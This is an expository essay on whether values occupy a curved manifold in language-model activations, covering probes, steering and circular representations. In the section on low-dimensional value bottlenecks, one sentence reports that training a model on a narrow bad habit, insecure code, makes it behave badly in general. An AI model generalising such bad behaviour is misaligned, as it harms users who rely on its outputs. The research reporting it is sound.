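# Do values have a measurable geometric structure inside language models, and what would show that they do not?

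## What a value representation is, and what it would mean for values to form a manifold

As a large language model processes a text, it computes long lists of numbers, and researchers can often tell from those numbers alone whether the text concerns fairness, security or personal power. The manifold hypothesis for values is that this value-related content occupies a continuous set of points in the space of possible numbers, rather than being scattered through it. The set may be curved, and only a few coordinates are needed to describe it. Mathematicians call such a set a manifold.

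Many tools for detecting or changing a model's behaviour through these numbers rely on straight lines. If the representation of values is curved, those tools will sometimes measure or change the wrong thing.

### Two maps of human values

Most researchers who look for an arrangement of values inside a model take their idea of what to look for from psychology.

The psychologist Shalom Schwartz arranged ten basic values in a circle. Schwartz (2022) describes values as desirable goals that serve as standards for judging actions, people and policies, and that each person ranks by importance. The values are placed so that pursuing one helps with its neighbours and conflicts with those on the opposite side. In order, they are self-direction, stimulation, hedonism, achievement, power, security, conformity and tradition (which share a wedge), benevolence, and universalism, which is next to self-direction.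 Schwartz summarises the conflicts as two oppositions. Openness to change (self-direction, stimulation) opposes conservation (security, conformity, tradition), and self-enhancement (power, achievement) opposes self-transcendence (universalism, benevolence). Hedonism belongs partly to openness and partly to self-enhancement. Schwartz adds that people do pursue conflicting values, but not in a single act.

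The circle originated as a map of people's priorities. The usual evidence for it comes from importance ratings, as Coelho, Hanel and colleagues (2018) explain in *Mapping the Structure of Human Values through Conceptual Representations*. Researchers ask many people how much each value matters to them, correlate the ratings, and draw a map that places values with similar ratings close together.

Moral Foundations Theory lists moral concerns and sorts them into two groups. Of the original five, care and fairness are the individualizing foundations, which protect individual people, and loyalty, authority and sanctity (or purity) are the binding foundations, which hold groups together. The theory doesn't arrange the foundations in a ring or pair them as opposites, so we can use it to test whether a model's representations fall into two clusters, but not whether they form a circle.

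The list of foundations keeps changing. Some researchers add liberty as a sixth. A revision in *Morality beyond the WEIRD* (2023), based on data from 25 populations, divides fairness into equality and proportionality (reward according to merit). Reblitz-Richardson (2026), in *How Language Models Organize and Structure Moral Knowledge*, counts care, fairness and liberty as individualizing. Abootorabi, Saghafian and colleagues (2026), in *Steering Geometry*, use the revised list and count only care and equality as individualizing, with proportionality as binding. The two papers therefore test different versions of the individualizing/binding split in language models. In people, the split seems better supported than any particular number of foundations. Zakharin and Bates (2021), in *Remapping the foundations of morality*, analysed questionnaire answers from 11,496 people and found that models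 with five foundations fit badly. Their best model had seven foundations but kept the two higher-level groups.

### From text to points in space

A language model cuts text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes them through a stack of layers. Each layer computes a new list of numbers, called an activation, for each token. OLMo-2 1B, a small open model from the research institute Ai2, has 16 layers and 2,048 numbers in each activation. The larger OLMo-2 7B has 32 layers and 4,096 numbers. Just as two numbers fix a point on a map, 2,048 numbers fix a point in a space of 2,048 dimensions, which is why researchers can talk about the geometry of values.

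A direction is a straight line through that space along which one property increases. If sentences about cruelty and kindness fall further along a line than sentences about furniture do, the line is a candidate for a care direction. Researchers find such lines with a linear probe, a simple classifier that multiplies each number in the activation by a learned weight, adds up the products and compares the total with a threshold. Reblitz-Richardson trained one probe per foundation at every layer. The care probe was trained on 32 sentences with care-related moral content and 32 neutral sentences of similar length, syntax and topic, each averaged into a single activation. The care direction is the probe's learned weights, rescaled to length one. Because the probe has 2,048 weights and only 64 training examples, many different directions would separate the examples equally well, so Reblitz-Richardson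 also retrained each probe 200 times on resampled pairs to measure how much the direction changed.

Cosine similarity measures how closely two directions align. It is 1 when they point the same way, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they point opposite ways. Two random directions in 2,048 dimensions typically have a cosine within a few hundredths of zero, so even a modest cosine can indicate that two directions are related. Reblitz-Richardson's six moral directions had an average cosine of 0.26 with one another, compared with 0.013 for directions for a matched set of non-moral concepts.

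That figure of 0.26 reflects something all six directions have in common, perhaps just the difference between moral and neutral text. To see how values differ from each other, researchers often subtract the average direction first (mean-centring). If six directions all have the same cosine with each other, centring turns every one of those cosines into −0.2, whether they started at 0.1 or at 0.8. Raw and centred cosines therefore measure different things, and a raw cosine from one study can't be compared with a centred cosine from another. A test of Schwartz's circle more or less requires centring, because power and universalism can hardly show up as opposites while their vectors share a large component of value talk.

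Principal component analysis finds the direction in which a cloud of points spreads most, then the direction of greatest remaining spread at right angles to it, and so on. If two components captured nearly all the spread among twenty value vectors, the vectors would lie close to a plane. Reblitz-Richardson counted how many components were needed to capture 90% of the spread among the six foundation directions, and found five at every layer, the most possible for six centred directions. The result rules out a single "morality" axis with all six foundations on it, but six vectors are too few to show much else about dimension.

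Small sets of values also limit what significance tests can show. Suppose the care, fairness and liberty directions are closer to each other than to the other three. With only six directions, some grouping will look good by chance. A permutation test checks for this by repeatedly shuffling the labels and measuring the difference in closeness again. The p-value is the share of shuffles that do at least as well as the real labels. Reblitz-Richardson ran this test and found no evidence for the individualizing/binding split. But six items divide into two groups of three in only ten ways, so the smallest possible p-value was 0.10, and even a perfect match with the theory would have missed the customary threshold of 0.05. A test on twenty values in a ring does not have this problem.

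A steering vector changes a model's activations, whereas probes and cosines only measure them. The simplest method, contrastive activation addition, starts from pairs of answers to the same question. For the value of security, one answer in each pair appeals to safety and the other is neutral. The researcher averages the activations for each kind of answer, subtracts one average from the other, and adds the difference to the model's activations while the model runs. Abootorabi and colleagues used this method and six others to steer models toward twenty values in a finer version of Schwartz's list. They scored each vector by how much more often steering made the model pick the value-aligned answer from two options.

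### Rings and bent rings

A manifold is a set of points that looks flat up close, whatever its overall shape. A ring is a simple example. A very short piece of it is almost a straight line, and you can locate any point on it, (cos z, sin z), with one number, the angle z. The ring's intrinsic dimension is therefore one. The smallest flat space that contains the whole ring is a plane, so the ring's linear dimension is two.

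Abootorabi and colleagues turn Schwartz's circle into numerical predictions by placing twenty values on a ring of radius 1, at equal steps of 18 degrees. The cosine is 0.95 between neighbouring values, 0 between values a quarter-turn apart, and −1 between opposite values. The distance between neighbours is about 0.31 whether it is measured in a straight line or along the ring. Between opposite values, the straight-line distance is 2, while the geodesic distance, the length of the shortest path along the ring, is 3.14.

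Two straight axes are enough to locate every point on this ring, but they don't show that the middle is empty. The average of the vectors for benevolence and power lies at the centre, which doesn't correspond to any value. Under a purely flat description, the centre would be a valid state, halfway between caring for others and dominating them.

A ring can also bend out of its plane. If each point has a third coordinate, ½ cos 2z, the ring rises and dips twice on its way round, like the rim of a saddle-shaped crisp. It still has one intrinsic dimension but now spans three linear dimensions, and further coordinates of the same kind would add more. From directly above, it still looks like a perfect circle. *The Origins of Representation Manifolds in Large Language Models* (Modell, Rubin-Delanchy and Whiteley, 2025) reports this kind of bending in a real model, Mistral 7B, in the activations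 for months and days of the week. The paper isolates these with a sparse autoencoder, which rewrites activations as sums of a few directions from a large learned dictionary. Earlier plots of the first two principal components had shown neat circles, but in three dimensions the circles weave up and down.

One reason a network might bend a ring is that later layers can then compute more from it with simple weighted sums. On a flat ring, a weighted sum has one peak and one trough, on opposite sides. It can measure how far a text favors others over oneself, but not how much the text concerns the self-versus-others question, whichever side it takes, because that quantity is high at both of those poles and low at openness and conservation. The third coordinate of the bent ring provides this quantity.

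Putting points in the right order is also a weaker result than getting the distances between them right. Modell and colleagues found that the small model GPT-2 represents the years of the twentieth century along a curve in almost perfect order, with a rank correlation above 0.99. But recent years lay further apart than early ones, and distances along the curve matched the calendar only after a logarithmic rescaling. A model could similarly have Schwartz's values in the right order, but with achievement and power very close together and a wide gap elsewhere. Schwartz's account specifies the order and the oppositions, and those who test it add equal steps of 18 degrees as a simplification.

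### One concept's manifold inside a sum

"Manifold hypothesis" is an old phrase in machine learning, and it also has a broader meaning that is easy to confuse with the one used here. In the broader sense, all the activations a model produces lie on or near a single low-dimensional manifold. Modell and colleagues make a similar observation, that representations in general tend to fall on low-dimensional manifolds. The hypothesis about values concerns only one concept, and it allows the same activation to represent many other things as well.

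Modell (2026), in *Probing for Representation Manifolds in Superposition*, gives this narrower idea a formula. For a single concept it comes down to:

x = φ(z) + η(ξ)

The letter x is the activation, and z is the state of the concept, for example a position on the value circle. The function φ (phi) assigns each state a different point in activation space. It is continuous, so neighbouring states get neighbouring points. All the points φ(z) make up the manifold. The letter ξ (xi) stands for everything else about the text, such as its topic, grammar and language, and η (eta) maps ξ into activation space too. The plus sign expresses an assumption about the model, which researchers call superposition, that it represents several things at once by adding their separate contributions.

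Under this formula, either hypothesis can be true without the other. φ(z) can trace a simple ring even if everything else, ξ, varies in thousands of ways and activations as a whole fill thousands of dimensions. All activations can also lie on one smooth manifold while the value content within it has no continuous arrangement. Testing whether all activations form one manifold therefore cannot show whether values do.

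The formula also shows why averaging can work. If z and ξ are statistically independent, as Modell assumes, the average activation over many texts in the same state z is φ(z) plus a constant. Subtracting one state's average from another's cancels the constant and leaves the difference between two points on the manifold. Values fit this assumption poorly, because texts about security tend to mention police, borders and passwords, while texts about benevolence tend to mention families. The averages then pick up those topics along with the values, so a ring of value vectors might reflect relationships among topics rather than values. Matched neutral sentences of the kind Reblitz-Richardson used reduce the problem only to the extent that the matching succeeds.

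Choosing z is also difficult for values. For years, z is obviously a position on a line, but for values a researcher has to take it from a theory. A single position on Schwartz's circle may be the wrong choice, because one argument can appeal to both security and tradition. Such a text is better described by a profile of twenty value strengths than by one angle. Modell and colleagues admit that their approach needs a reasonable starting guess about a concept's shape, and they name emotions as a concept whose shape is hard to guess.

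Much work on language models starts from the linear representation hypothesis, the idea that the features that matter can be read off with weighted sums. Modell points out that manifolds are compatible with this hypothesis. A ring in a plane is curved, for example, but two weighted sums are enough to recover the position of every point on it.

### Recognising, rating and prioritising

Researchers use "value representation" for at least three different things. Suppose a model reads a proposal to install cameras in a park. Its activations may encode that the proposal appeals to security, which is recognition of a value. They may also encode a rating of the cameras as a better plan than the alternative. Or the model may have a more lasting property that makes it favour security over privacy across many such decisions, which can be called the model's own priorities.

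Evidence about one of these does not necessarily apply to the others. A model must recognise appeals to power to understand political speeches well, but this does not mean that it favours power. Reblitz-Richardson's probes separate moral sentences from neutral ones in models that have not been trained as assistants, so they provide evidence only about recognition. The steering experiments by Abootorabi and colleagues are harder to classify. They show that steering along a certain vector changes which of two answers the model picks, which is evidence about choice, but they do not show which values the model would favour without steering.

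The same distinction appears in research on people. Over seven studies, Coelho and colleagues asked 1,086 people in Britain and Brazil what value words mean, rather than how much the values matter to them. Participants rated pairs of values for similarity, sorted values into piles or laid them out in space. The resulting maps broadly agreed with Schwartz's circle, so knowing what value words mean can be enough to produce it. A language model that has learned those meanings might show the circle for the same reason, so finding it there would be weak evidence about what the model prioritises.

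Data on the meaning and the importance of values can give roughly the same circle on average, even though one only weakly predicts the other for individual pairs of values. Coelho and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which the judged similarity of two values correlated at −0.26 with the difference in their importance to the participant. The correlation is negative, as expected, because values that seemed more similar differed less in importance, but it explains only about 7% of the variance.

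### Four claims

The manifold hypothesis for values has no standard formulation. People who find it plausible may have in mind anything from "related values have similar vectors" to "the model steers by a curved map of values", and evidence for the modest version does little for the ambitious one. It helps to separate four claims, from weakest to strongest:

1. Structure claim: similarities between value representations follow a reliable, non-random pattern.
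2. Low-dimension claim: a few coordinates account for most of the variation in value content.
3. Curvature claim: value content lies on a continuous bent set, so that flat axes alone misdescribe it.
4. Use claim: the model's choices depend on where its activations lie on that set.

Each claim entails the ones above it in the list, and none entails the ones below.

At most two directions in a plane can be at right angles to each other, so if twenty values vary mainly within a plane, most of them must resemble or oppose one another. That pattern is reliable if it recurs in fresh samples of text, though it need not be Schwartz's. Values can also have structure without being low-dimensional. Reblitz-Richardson's six moral directions resemble each other far more than the non-moral ones do, yet they spread over as many dimensions as six vectors can.

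"A few coordinates" must refer to the set's intrinsic dimension, the number of coordinates needed to locate a point along it. For example, capturing a ring that bends through ten dimensions takes ten principal components, but one angle is enough to locate any point on it. A low number of principal components therefore supports the claim that the set is low-dimensional, but a high number does not refute it.

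The curvature claim entails low dimension because it assumes a set with few intrinsic dimensions. Again, the reverse does not hold. Value content might work like two independent sliders, one for openness against conservation and one for self-enhancement against self-transcendence, with every combination possible, including the middle. That set would be low-dimensional and flat. Twenty labelled points in a circle cannot show whether the set is curved or flat, because they might be twenty separate clusters with nothing between them. Evidence for a continuous curved set would have to include texts that fall between the named values, with activations that lie along the ring and not in its centre.

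The use claim is about position on the bent set, so it assumes that the set exists. A more common but weaker finding is that pushing along a single straight direction changes what a model chooses. This shows that the direction matters but doesn't establish the shape, since a ring, a flat sheet or a bundle of unrelated directions could all produce the same result.

Modell has come closer to showing the full claim, but for release years, a much simpler concept than values. Modell used a method called the Manifold Probe to estimate the curve that represents release years in the model Llama 2-7b, then altered the activations for the titles of songs, films and books by adding vectors that trace this curve. The model's answers about release dates moved towards the year each vector represented. The effect was strongest around layers 8 and 14 and had vanished by layer 20. To run a similar experiment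 on values, researchers would move a model's activations along the ring from benevolence through universalism to self-direction and test whether its choices reflect those values in that order.

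## The view that values lie on a continuous curved set

The researchers who have done most to show that language models use curved representations study calendars, colours and counting, and rarely discuss values. Their general claim is that when a concept comes in degrees or positions, as dates, hues and ages do, a model tends to represent it as a continuous curve or sheet whose layout follows the concept's own. If a value is a concept like any other, with neighbours and opposites, it should have a position on such a curve or sheet too. This last step is an inference, and most of the experiments test only the general claim.

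### How distance in a concept could become distance in a model

Modell and colleagues give the view its most explicit theory. They use "feature" to mean a concept that a model represents, and they define a feature as a metric space, which is a set of states with a distance between each pair. For the date feature, the states are the days of the year, and the distance between two dates is the number of days separating them, counted the shorter way around the year, so 31 December is one day from 1 January. A concept that is only ever present or absent is a metric space with a single state.

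The theory makes two assumptions. The first, familiar from the map φ, is that each state has its own direction and neighbouring states have neighbouring directions. An interval of states therefore becomes an unbroken curve, a circle of states becomes a closed loop, and seven separate states become seven separate points. The second is that, for states close together, the cosine similarity between their directions depends only on how far apart the states are, and falls as that distance grows.

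This is enough to link the two kinds of distance. For two vectors of length one, the squared straight-line distance is 2 − 2 × cosine. When two states are a very small distance d apart, their cosine is roughly 1 − c·d², where the constant c describes how quickly similarity starts to fall. The squared distance between the activations is then about 2c·d², so the distance is about √(2c) times d. A long path consists of many tiny steps, all stretched by this same factor, so the whole path is stretched by it too. On the plain ring, c is ½ and the factor is 1, so the distance along the ring between opposite values, 3.14, equals the angle between them in radians.

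If both assumptions hold, researchers can measure distances along the manifold and recover the distances in the concept, up to a choice of unit. But the second assumption covers only close neighbours, so the theory gives no particular meaning to the cosine between benevolence and power, which are far apart on Schwartz's circle. To measure that distance, a researcher would need many texts expressing intermediate values, spaced closely enough that the short distances between neighbours can be added up.

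Modell and colleagues tested the theory on GPT-2's activations for calendar years, and on text embeddings (single vectors that summarise a whole text) for dates and colour names. They linked each point to its nearest neighbours and compared the lengths of the shortest routes through this network with the distances they had assumed. The correlation was 0.97 for dates and 0.99 for years, using the logarithmic rescaling mentioned earlier (counted back from 2019, the year of GPT-2's release). Colours followed the order of the colour wheel, but their distances matched only weakly.

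The order of the years is stronger evidence than the 0.99, because the logarithmic scale was chosen only after ordinary calendar distance fit poorly.

The text embeddings also matched well only after all but a few principal components were discarded, and some of the discarded ones had clear structure. Researchers studying values would have even more freedom in making such choices, since nobody knows the right distances between values in advance.

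### Weekdays, months and characters in a line

The best-known curved representations come from *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (Engels, Michaud and colleagues, 2024). Engels and colleagues looked for features that need at least two dimensions and do not split into simpler parts, at a time when many researchers assumed that every feature was a single direction. A ring meets this definition because knowing one coordinate of a point on it leaves only two possibilities for the other. Latitude and longitude vary more or less independently, so a feature that combines them can be split in two.

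To find such features, Engels and colleagues grouped similar directions from the dictionaries of sparse autoencoders and plotted the activations reconstructed from each group. In GPT-2, one group's plot showed the days of the week in order around a circle, and others showed the same for months and for the years of the twentieth century. Mistral 7B also had circles for days and months. *Symmetries in language statistics shape the geometry of model representations* traces such shapes to regularities in how words occur together. Engels and colleagues could not explain why their search found so few other interpretable shapes.

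They then tested whether models use the circles to answer questions such as which day comes two days after Monday. Mistral 7B answered 31 of 49 weekday questions and 125 of 144 month questions correctly. The researchers moved the model's position on the circle from one day to another and set the rest of the activation to its average. In early layers, this shifted the answer almost as much as replacing the entire activation. GPT-2 has the circles too, but it got only 8 of 49 weekday questions right, about what guessing would give.

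A model that can do arithmetic with months may not use its circle of months to do it. Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026), in *Arithmetic in the Wild*, studied how Llama 3.1 8B works out which month comes six months after August. The model computes 6 + 8 = 14 with the same base-10 addition it uses for other tasks and then converts 14 to February, rather than moving around its circle of months. It may still use the circle to store which month the question mentions, which would fit the results of Engels and colleagues. Similarly, a model could represent Schwartz's circle of values but resolve conflicts between values by some other means.

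Counting characters is a better example of a model computing with a curve. To predict text with a fixed line width, a model has to compute whether the next word will fit on the line, although it receives tokens rather than letters. Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2026), in *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, worked out how Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku does this. They averaged the model's activations for each count from 1 to 150 characters since the last line break. The 150 averages lie along a twisting curve whose intrinsic dimension is one, although it takes six principal components to capture 95% of their variation.

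A linear probe also predicts the count with an R² of 0.985 (1 would be perfect), so a linear probe's success doesn't show that the representation is straight. Gurnee and colleagues explain the curve as a compromise. Giving each of 150 counts its own dimension would use more dimensions than necessary, while a single line would make nearby counts too hard to tell apart. A curve that ripples through a few dimensions keeps them distinct.

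The researchers also changed the count inside the model. In one prompt, the line was 42 characters long and the next word, "aluminum", would not fit. When they replaced the average activation for 42 with the average for another count, the model changed its prediction about whether to break the line. Changing only the six-dimensional part was enough. They also found attention heads (components that move information between tokens) that rotate the curve for the current count relative to the curve for the line width, so that the two align near the end of the line. This evidence comes close to establishing the full use claim for a quantity that has a definite value at every token.

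### Steering along the curve

If a concept lies on a curve, adding a straight steering vector may push the model into states it doesn't normally reach. Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues tested this in Llama 3.1 8B with arithmetic problems about weekdays, months, letters and ages (*Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*, 2026).

They fitted one curve to the model's activations and another to its behaviour. For the activation curve, they took activations from layer 28 of 32, reduced them to 64 dimensions, averaged those that shared a correct answer, and drew a smooth curve through the averages. For the behaviour curve, they recorded the probability the model gave to each possible answer, with one extra category for all other words. They averaged these probabilities by correct answer, took square roots so that ordinary distances would measure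 how much two sets of probabilities differ, and fitted a curve to the results. The behaviour curve for weekdays is also a loop, because a model that favours Friday gives most of the remaining probability to Thursday and Saturday.

Distances along the two curves had a correlation of 0.99 for weekdays, 0.89 for months and 0.999 for both letters and ages, so the curves are nearly isometric, meaning that one preserves the distances of the other up to scale. Straight-line distances between the same activations gave lower correlations of 0.89 for weekdays, 0.53 for months, 0.71 for letters and 0.36 for ages.

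The steering experiments compared two routes between the same endpoints. Along the curve from Monday to Thursday, the model's preferred answer moved through Tuesday and Wednesday. Along the straight line, probability jumped between non-adjacent days, and in some tasks unrelated words became more likely than any single valid answer near the midpoint. This happened because the straight line cuts across the inside of the loop, where the model's activations for these questions do not normally lie. Wurgaft and colleagues found that outputs along the straight line strayed from the behaviour curve 2.8 times as far, on average, as outputs along the curved route. They also chose a path along the behaviour curve and searched for activations that would produce it. These activations followed the activation curve better than a straight line did, though the fit for ages was far from perfect (an R² of 0.47,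 against 0.24 for the line).

Another of their experiments is closer to what a map of values would require. The researchers assigned arbitrary words to the squares of a five-by-five grid and showed the model a long random walk across it. The model's activations formed a curved sheet that matched the grid, and the researchers could change the row while leaving the column almost unchanged. The equivalent for values would be to move a model from conservation towards openness without also making it more or less selfish.

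If values lie on a curved manifold, steering a model along it from power to benevolence should follow the shorter way round Schwartz's circle, through security, conformity and tradition. Halfway along, the model's output should emphasize order and duty, whereas steering in a straight line should produce incoherent output or a sudden switch. Wurgaft and colleagues did not try anything like this. The answers in their tasks are themselves days or ages, so the output directly reflects the shape of the concept. They say that abstract concepts such as refusal and sycophancy remain untested and may require several combined shapes or a different kind of object.

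### Is there anything between Tuesday and Wednesday?

A smooth curve can be drawn through the averages for the seven weekdays even if the model doesn't use the points on the curve between them. Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026), in *Spokes, not a Ring*, tested those points directly, mainly in Llama 3.1 8B, and found that the weekdays behave like seven separate states that happen to lie in a circle.

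They first repeated the steering at layer 2 instead of layer 28. The output then changed in steps, moving little near each weekday and rapidly in between. The smooth transitions that Wurgaft and colleagues saw occur when the intervention is close to the output, where changing the activation changes the answer fairly directly.

As a sign of continuity, Engels and colleagues reported that "very early" on a given day moved the activation slightly towards the previous day, and "very late" moved it towards the next. Gupta and colleagues saw the same shifts, but explicit clock times moved the activation by at most 6.3 degrees, while neighbouring days were 44 to 60 degrees apart. Phrases unrelated to time, such as "very rainy", caused shifts of similar size. Steering halfway to the next day changed the model's predicted time for an event by less than 0.02 hours, whereas an equally large push off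 the ring changed it by one to two hours.

The researchers also collected nearly 50,000 excerpts of ordinary web text ending in a weekday and swapped in the other six days to separate the effect of the day from the effect of the context. After they removed the shift common to all seven versions of an excerpt, the activations still fell into seven clusters with gaps between them.

This is a serious problem for the claim that the weekday circle is continuous, but less so for Modell and colleagues' general theory, which predicts seven separate points for the seven weekdays. Gupta and colleagues note that a naturally continuous concept such as colour might behave differently. They also caution that low sensitivity to small pushes, which they used as a sign of a normal activation, is not yet fully understood.

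One of their results complicates the search for a value circle. Sentences such as "Usually on Monday, sometimes on Tuesday, her flight leaves" moved the activation towards the centre of the ring, along the spoke for one of the two days, rather than to a point on the ring between them. If values behave in the same way, the activation for a text that expresses a conflict between security and freedom might lie inside the circle, so finding activations there would not by itself show that the representation is a flat sheet.

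### Why values might have a manifold too

Schwartz's theory is the most natural way to extend the idea from calendars to values, because it describes the circle of values as a continuum of motivations. Researchers have divided the circle into ten values, and later into nineteen, without changing the basic arrangement. If the divisions are partly conventional, positions between the named values should also correspond to motivations. For example, a wish for a strong army might fall between power and security. Values would then be more like hues, which have names but shade into each other, than like weekdays.

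A second argument is that values are concepts. *Computational anatomy of human values*, a 2023 essay that draws on neuroscience and machine learning, argues that human values are mainly linguistic concepts, which people learn largely through language and which then become attached to behaviour. The essay describes itself as speculative and probably wrong in many details. If its main point is right, a model trained on human language could acquire value concepts much as it acquires other concepts, and they might have the same kind of geometry. This argument applies better to how a model recognises values than to the model's own priorities, because the essay treats the link between concept and behaviour as a separate process.

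Some writers on AI alignment also expect values to have few dimensions. *Value Learning Needs a Low-Dimensional Bottleneck*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that evolution had to act on human motivation through a few narrow channels, so that small genetic changes could alter behaviour in limited ways. The post supports this with a formula for how many examples of behaviour an observer needs to infer someone's goals. The formula gives at least 20 billion examples for 1,000 dimensions of value and a long time horizon, and about 200 times fewer for ten dimensions. Since people do learn each other's values to some extent, the lower number of dimensions looks more plausible.

 

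The post's readers disagreed about what this implies for language models. One pointed to experiments in which training a model on a narrow bad habit, such as writing insecure code, makes it behave badly in general, and one or a few directions in its activations control the effect. Another replied that a model probably also has only a few directions for "elephant", and that this doesn't make the concept simple. A direction can indicate how good something is while the knowledge of what counts as good is spread across the rest of the model. The post's author added that the argument concerns evolved creatures and that an AI system might have no such bottleneck. Even if the argument applies to models, it supports the low-dimension claim but is not evidence about curvature.

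Cahyawijaya, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *High-Dimension Human Value Representation in Large Language Models*, argue instead for representing values in many dimensions. An earlier version, *High-Dimension Human Value Representation* (2024), argues that the 6, 10 or 19 dimensions used in the usual surveys are probably too few to give a full picture of the values in language models. They learned their high-dimensional representation, UniVaR, from the value-related answers of eight models, and applied it to 15 models and 25 languages.

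Their objection is strong against the view that a survey's axes describe values completely, but weaker against the manifold hypothesis, because a set with few intrinsic dimensions can occupy many linear ones, as the character-count curve does. UniVaR also works from what models write, so it cannot show how activations inside any one model are arranged. Neither can *Do LLMs Have Values?* (2026), which constructs what it calls a "value manifold" from human answers to the World Values Survey and places models on it. That manifold is for comparing models with people, and it would exist whatever shape values had in activation space.

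### What a model has to keep track of

The well-established curves represent quantities with a known order that helps the model predict text. Chaudhari, in *The learning dynamics of geometric structure in transformers*, trained a small model to predict line breaks and found that the counting curve emerged as the predictions became accurate. It is less clear that a model needs a value circle. Knowing that people who praise tradition often praise obedience too would help it predict what a speaker will say next, but a list of such associations might work as well as a continuous ring.

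*Geometry of Ordinal Representations in Language Models* (Bassi and Tomar, 2026) is the most useful test of how far the curves generalise. Bassi and Tomar examined how three open models represent ordered quantities: the nesting depth of brackets, the indentation of Python code, the row and column of a table cell, and the order of magnitude of a number. For each quantity, they averaged the activations at each level and counted the principal components needed to capture 90% of the variation among the averages.

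Bracket depth and table column, which the authors say a model can read locally from the tokens, needed one component. Indentation needed two or three, and table row needed one to four depending on the model. Number size, which requires the model to extract meaning from the text, needed four or five, and the averages showed no clear progression from small to large. Linear probes could still recover number size moderately well, with R² between 0.54 and 0.69 on new examples, so a property can be readable from activations without lying on a tidy curve. Values usually have to be inferred from a whole passage, so on this evidence they look more like number size than bracket depth.

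Even the clean cases have weaknesses. If one component captures over 90% of the variation, the averages lie close to a straight line, which is evidence of low dimension rather than curvature. In one model, the averages for bracket depths 2 to 10 were nearly identical and only depth 0 was clearly different, which is closer to an on/off signal than a scale. The bracket probes were at least 99% accurate on their training data but only 53–57% accurate on new data. Averages can also fall on a line even when the individual activations are widely scattered.

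The messy result for number size may also be partly an artefact of the method. In *Language Models Learn Universal Representations of Numbers and Why You Should Care*, Štefánik and colleagues find that different families of models represent numbers with nearly the same wave-like patterns, and that researchers who ignore these patterns can misjudge how accurately models encode numbers. Sorting numbers by power of ten and looking for a simple progression could therefore miss a different regular structure. Similarly, a search that assumes values form Schwartz's circle could miss some other structure in them.

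Words that carry meaning can still form an ordered sequence inside a model. *Emergent Ordinal Geometry in Transformers Trained on Local Comparisons* (2026) reports that adjectives of size do so in a pretrained language model, running in a tight sequence from words for small things to "enormous" and "gigantic". Each ordered concept in the study has its own subspace, so the model has no general-purpose scale on which values could be placed. Size adjectives also carry their meaning in a single word, so the names of values might form a similarly neat arrangement while passages that appeal to those values do not. The same might be true of emotions, which psychologists often map by pleasantness and intensity (valence and arousal).

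## The view that values are straight directions

Most researchers who try to read or change values inside a model assume that each value is a straight direction, which is a simpler structure than a ring or a sheet. On this view, the further an activation lies along the direction for security, for example, the more strongly the text appeals to security. When a text appeals to several values at once, their contributions add up.

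Earlier, φ(z) stood for the value part of an activation. On this view it becomes a plain sum:

φ = s₁v₁ + s₂v₂ + … + sₖvₖ

Each v is a fixed vector for one value, and each s is the strength of that value in the text. Doubling s doubles the distance along the line and leaves the direction unchanged.

The view that values are straight directions applies the linear representation hypothesis to values. Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, distinguish a strong version, in which every feature is a direction, from a weak version, in which some features are. The circular representations of weekdays and months already count against the strong version. The weak version is very hard to refute, because showing that one feature is not a direction does not show whether others are. Lee and colleagues conclude that a linear claim is testable only if it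 specifies the model, the layer, the feature and the data. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (2026) likewise describes the linear representation hypothesis as a family of hypotheses.

Whether a linear probe succeeds can depend on which feature it is trained to detect. In a model trained on records of the board game Othello, linear probes distinguished black pieces from white only 62–75% of the time, but probes that distinguished the current player's pieces from the opponent's were 99% accurate. A failed search for a "tradition" direction might therefore mean only that the model represents values in different categories from Schwartz's.

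### Angles without curves

This view is compatible with the structure claim, because straight directions can be at any angle to each other. For example, benevolence and universalism might be 45 degrees apart, and benevolence and power 120 degrees apart. The view is also compatible with the low-dimension claim, since ten value directions could all lie in the same flat three-dimensional subspace.

The disagreement is about whether the structure is curved. If the strength of each value direction can vary freely, sums of the directions fill the whole flat subspace, including the middle that a ring leaves empty. An activation in the middle might come from a text that appeals mildly to both benevolence and power.

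Kozlowski and Boutyline (2026), in *Semantic Structure of Feature Space in Large Language Models*, found that straight directions in language models partly reflect how people rate words and how those ratings relate to one another. They built 32 axes, such as soft–hard and equal–unequal, by averaging the differences between the words in ten pairs of opposites. They then measured where 360 other words fell along each axis and compared the results with ratings from a survey of 1,750 people in the United States. For Llama models with 3 billion and 70 billion parameters, the correlations ranged from just over 0.3 to above 0.8, depending on the axis. Axes that pointed in similar directions in the model also tended to be ones on which people rated words similarly.

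Three principal components captured over 45% of the variation among the axes in the smaller model and over 33% in the larger one. If the axes had all been at right angles, three components would have captured about 9%. This is strong evidence that the axes share structure, but three components would have to capture more of the variation to support the low-dimension claim.

If values are straight directions, pushing an activation a distance t along one axis moves it t × cosine along another, so the side effects of steering should grow with the cosine between the two axes. For example, a push towards "beautiful" should also make the model more likely to call a piano "soft". Kozlowski and Boutyline found that side effects do grow with the cosine, but their method could not have detected a bend, because it defines each axis as the difference between two opposite words, which is always a straight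 line.

### A direction for what the model would rather do

*Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models* (Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues, 2026) provides the most thorough evidence for a straight direction that affects choices. The researchers repeatedly gave a model two tasks and recorded which one it chose to complete. The 6,000 tasks included ordinary user requests, competition mathematics, harmful requests and dilemmas. The researchers used these choices to fit a utility for each task, a number set so that the model tends to pick the task with the higher utility.

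They then showed the model each task alone and trained a linear probe to predict its utility from the activation at the end of the user's message. They call the probe's weights the preference vector. On new tasks, its predictions correlated with the fitted utilities at 0.87 for Google's Gemma-3-27B and 0.94 for Alibaba's Qwen-3.5-122B. When they left a whole topic out of the training data, the correlations for unseen topics were 0.83 and 0.87.

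Gilg and colleagues tested whether the vector is an evaluative representation, one that encodes how favourable something is to the model in its current context. Representing ice cream as good is evaluative, while representing it as cold is descriptive. If the vector is evaluative, it should predict preferences across tasks and contexts, its reading should change when the model's preference for a task changes, and steering along it should change the model's choices.

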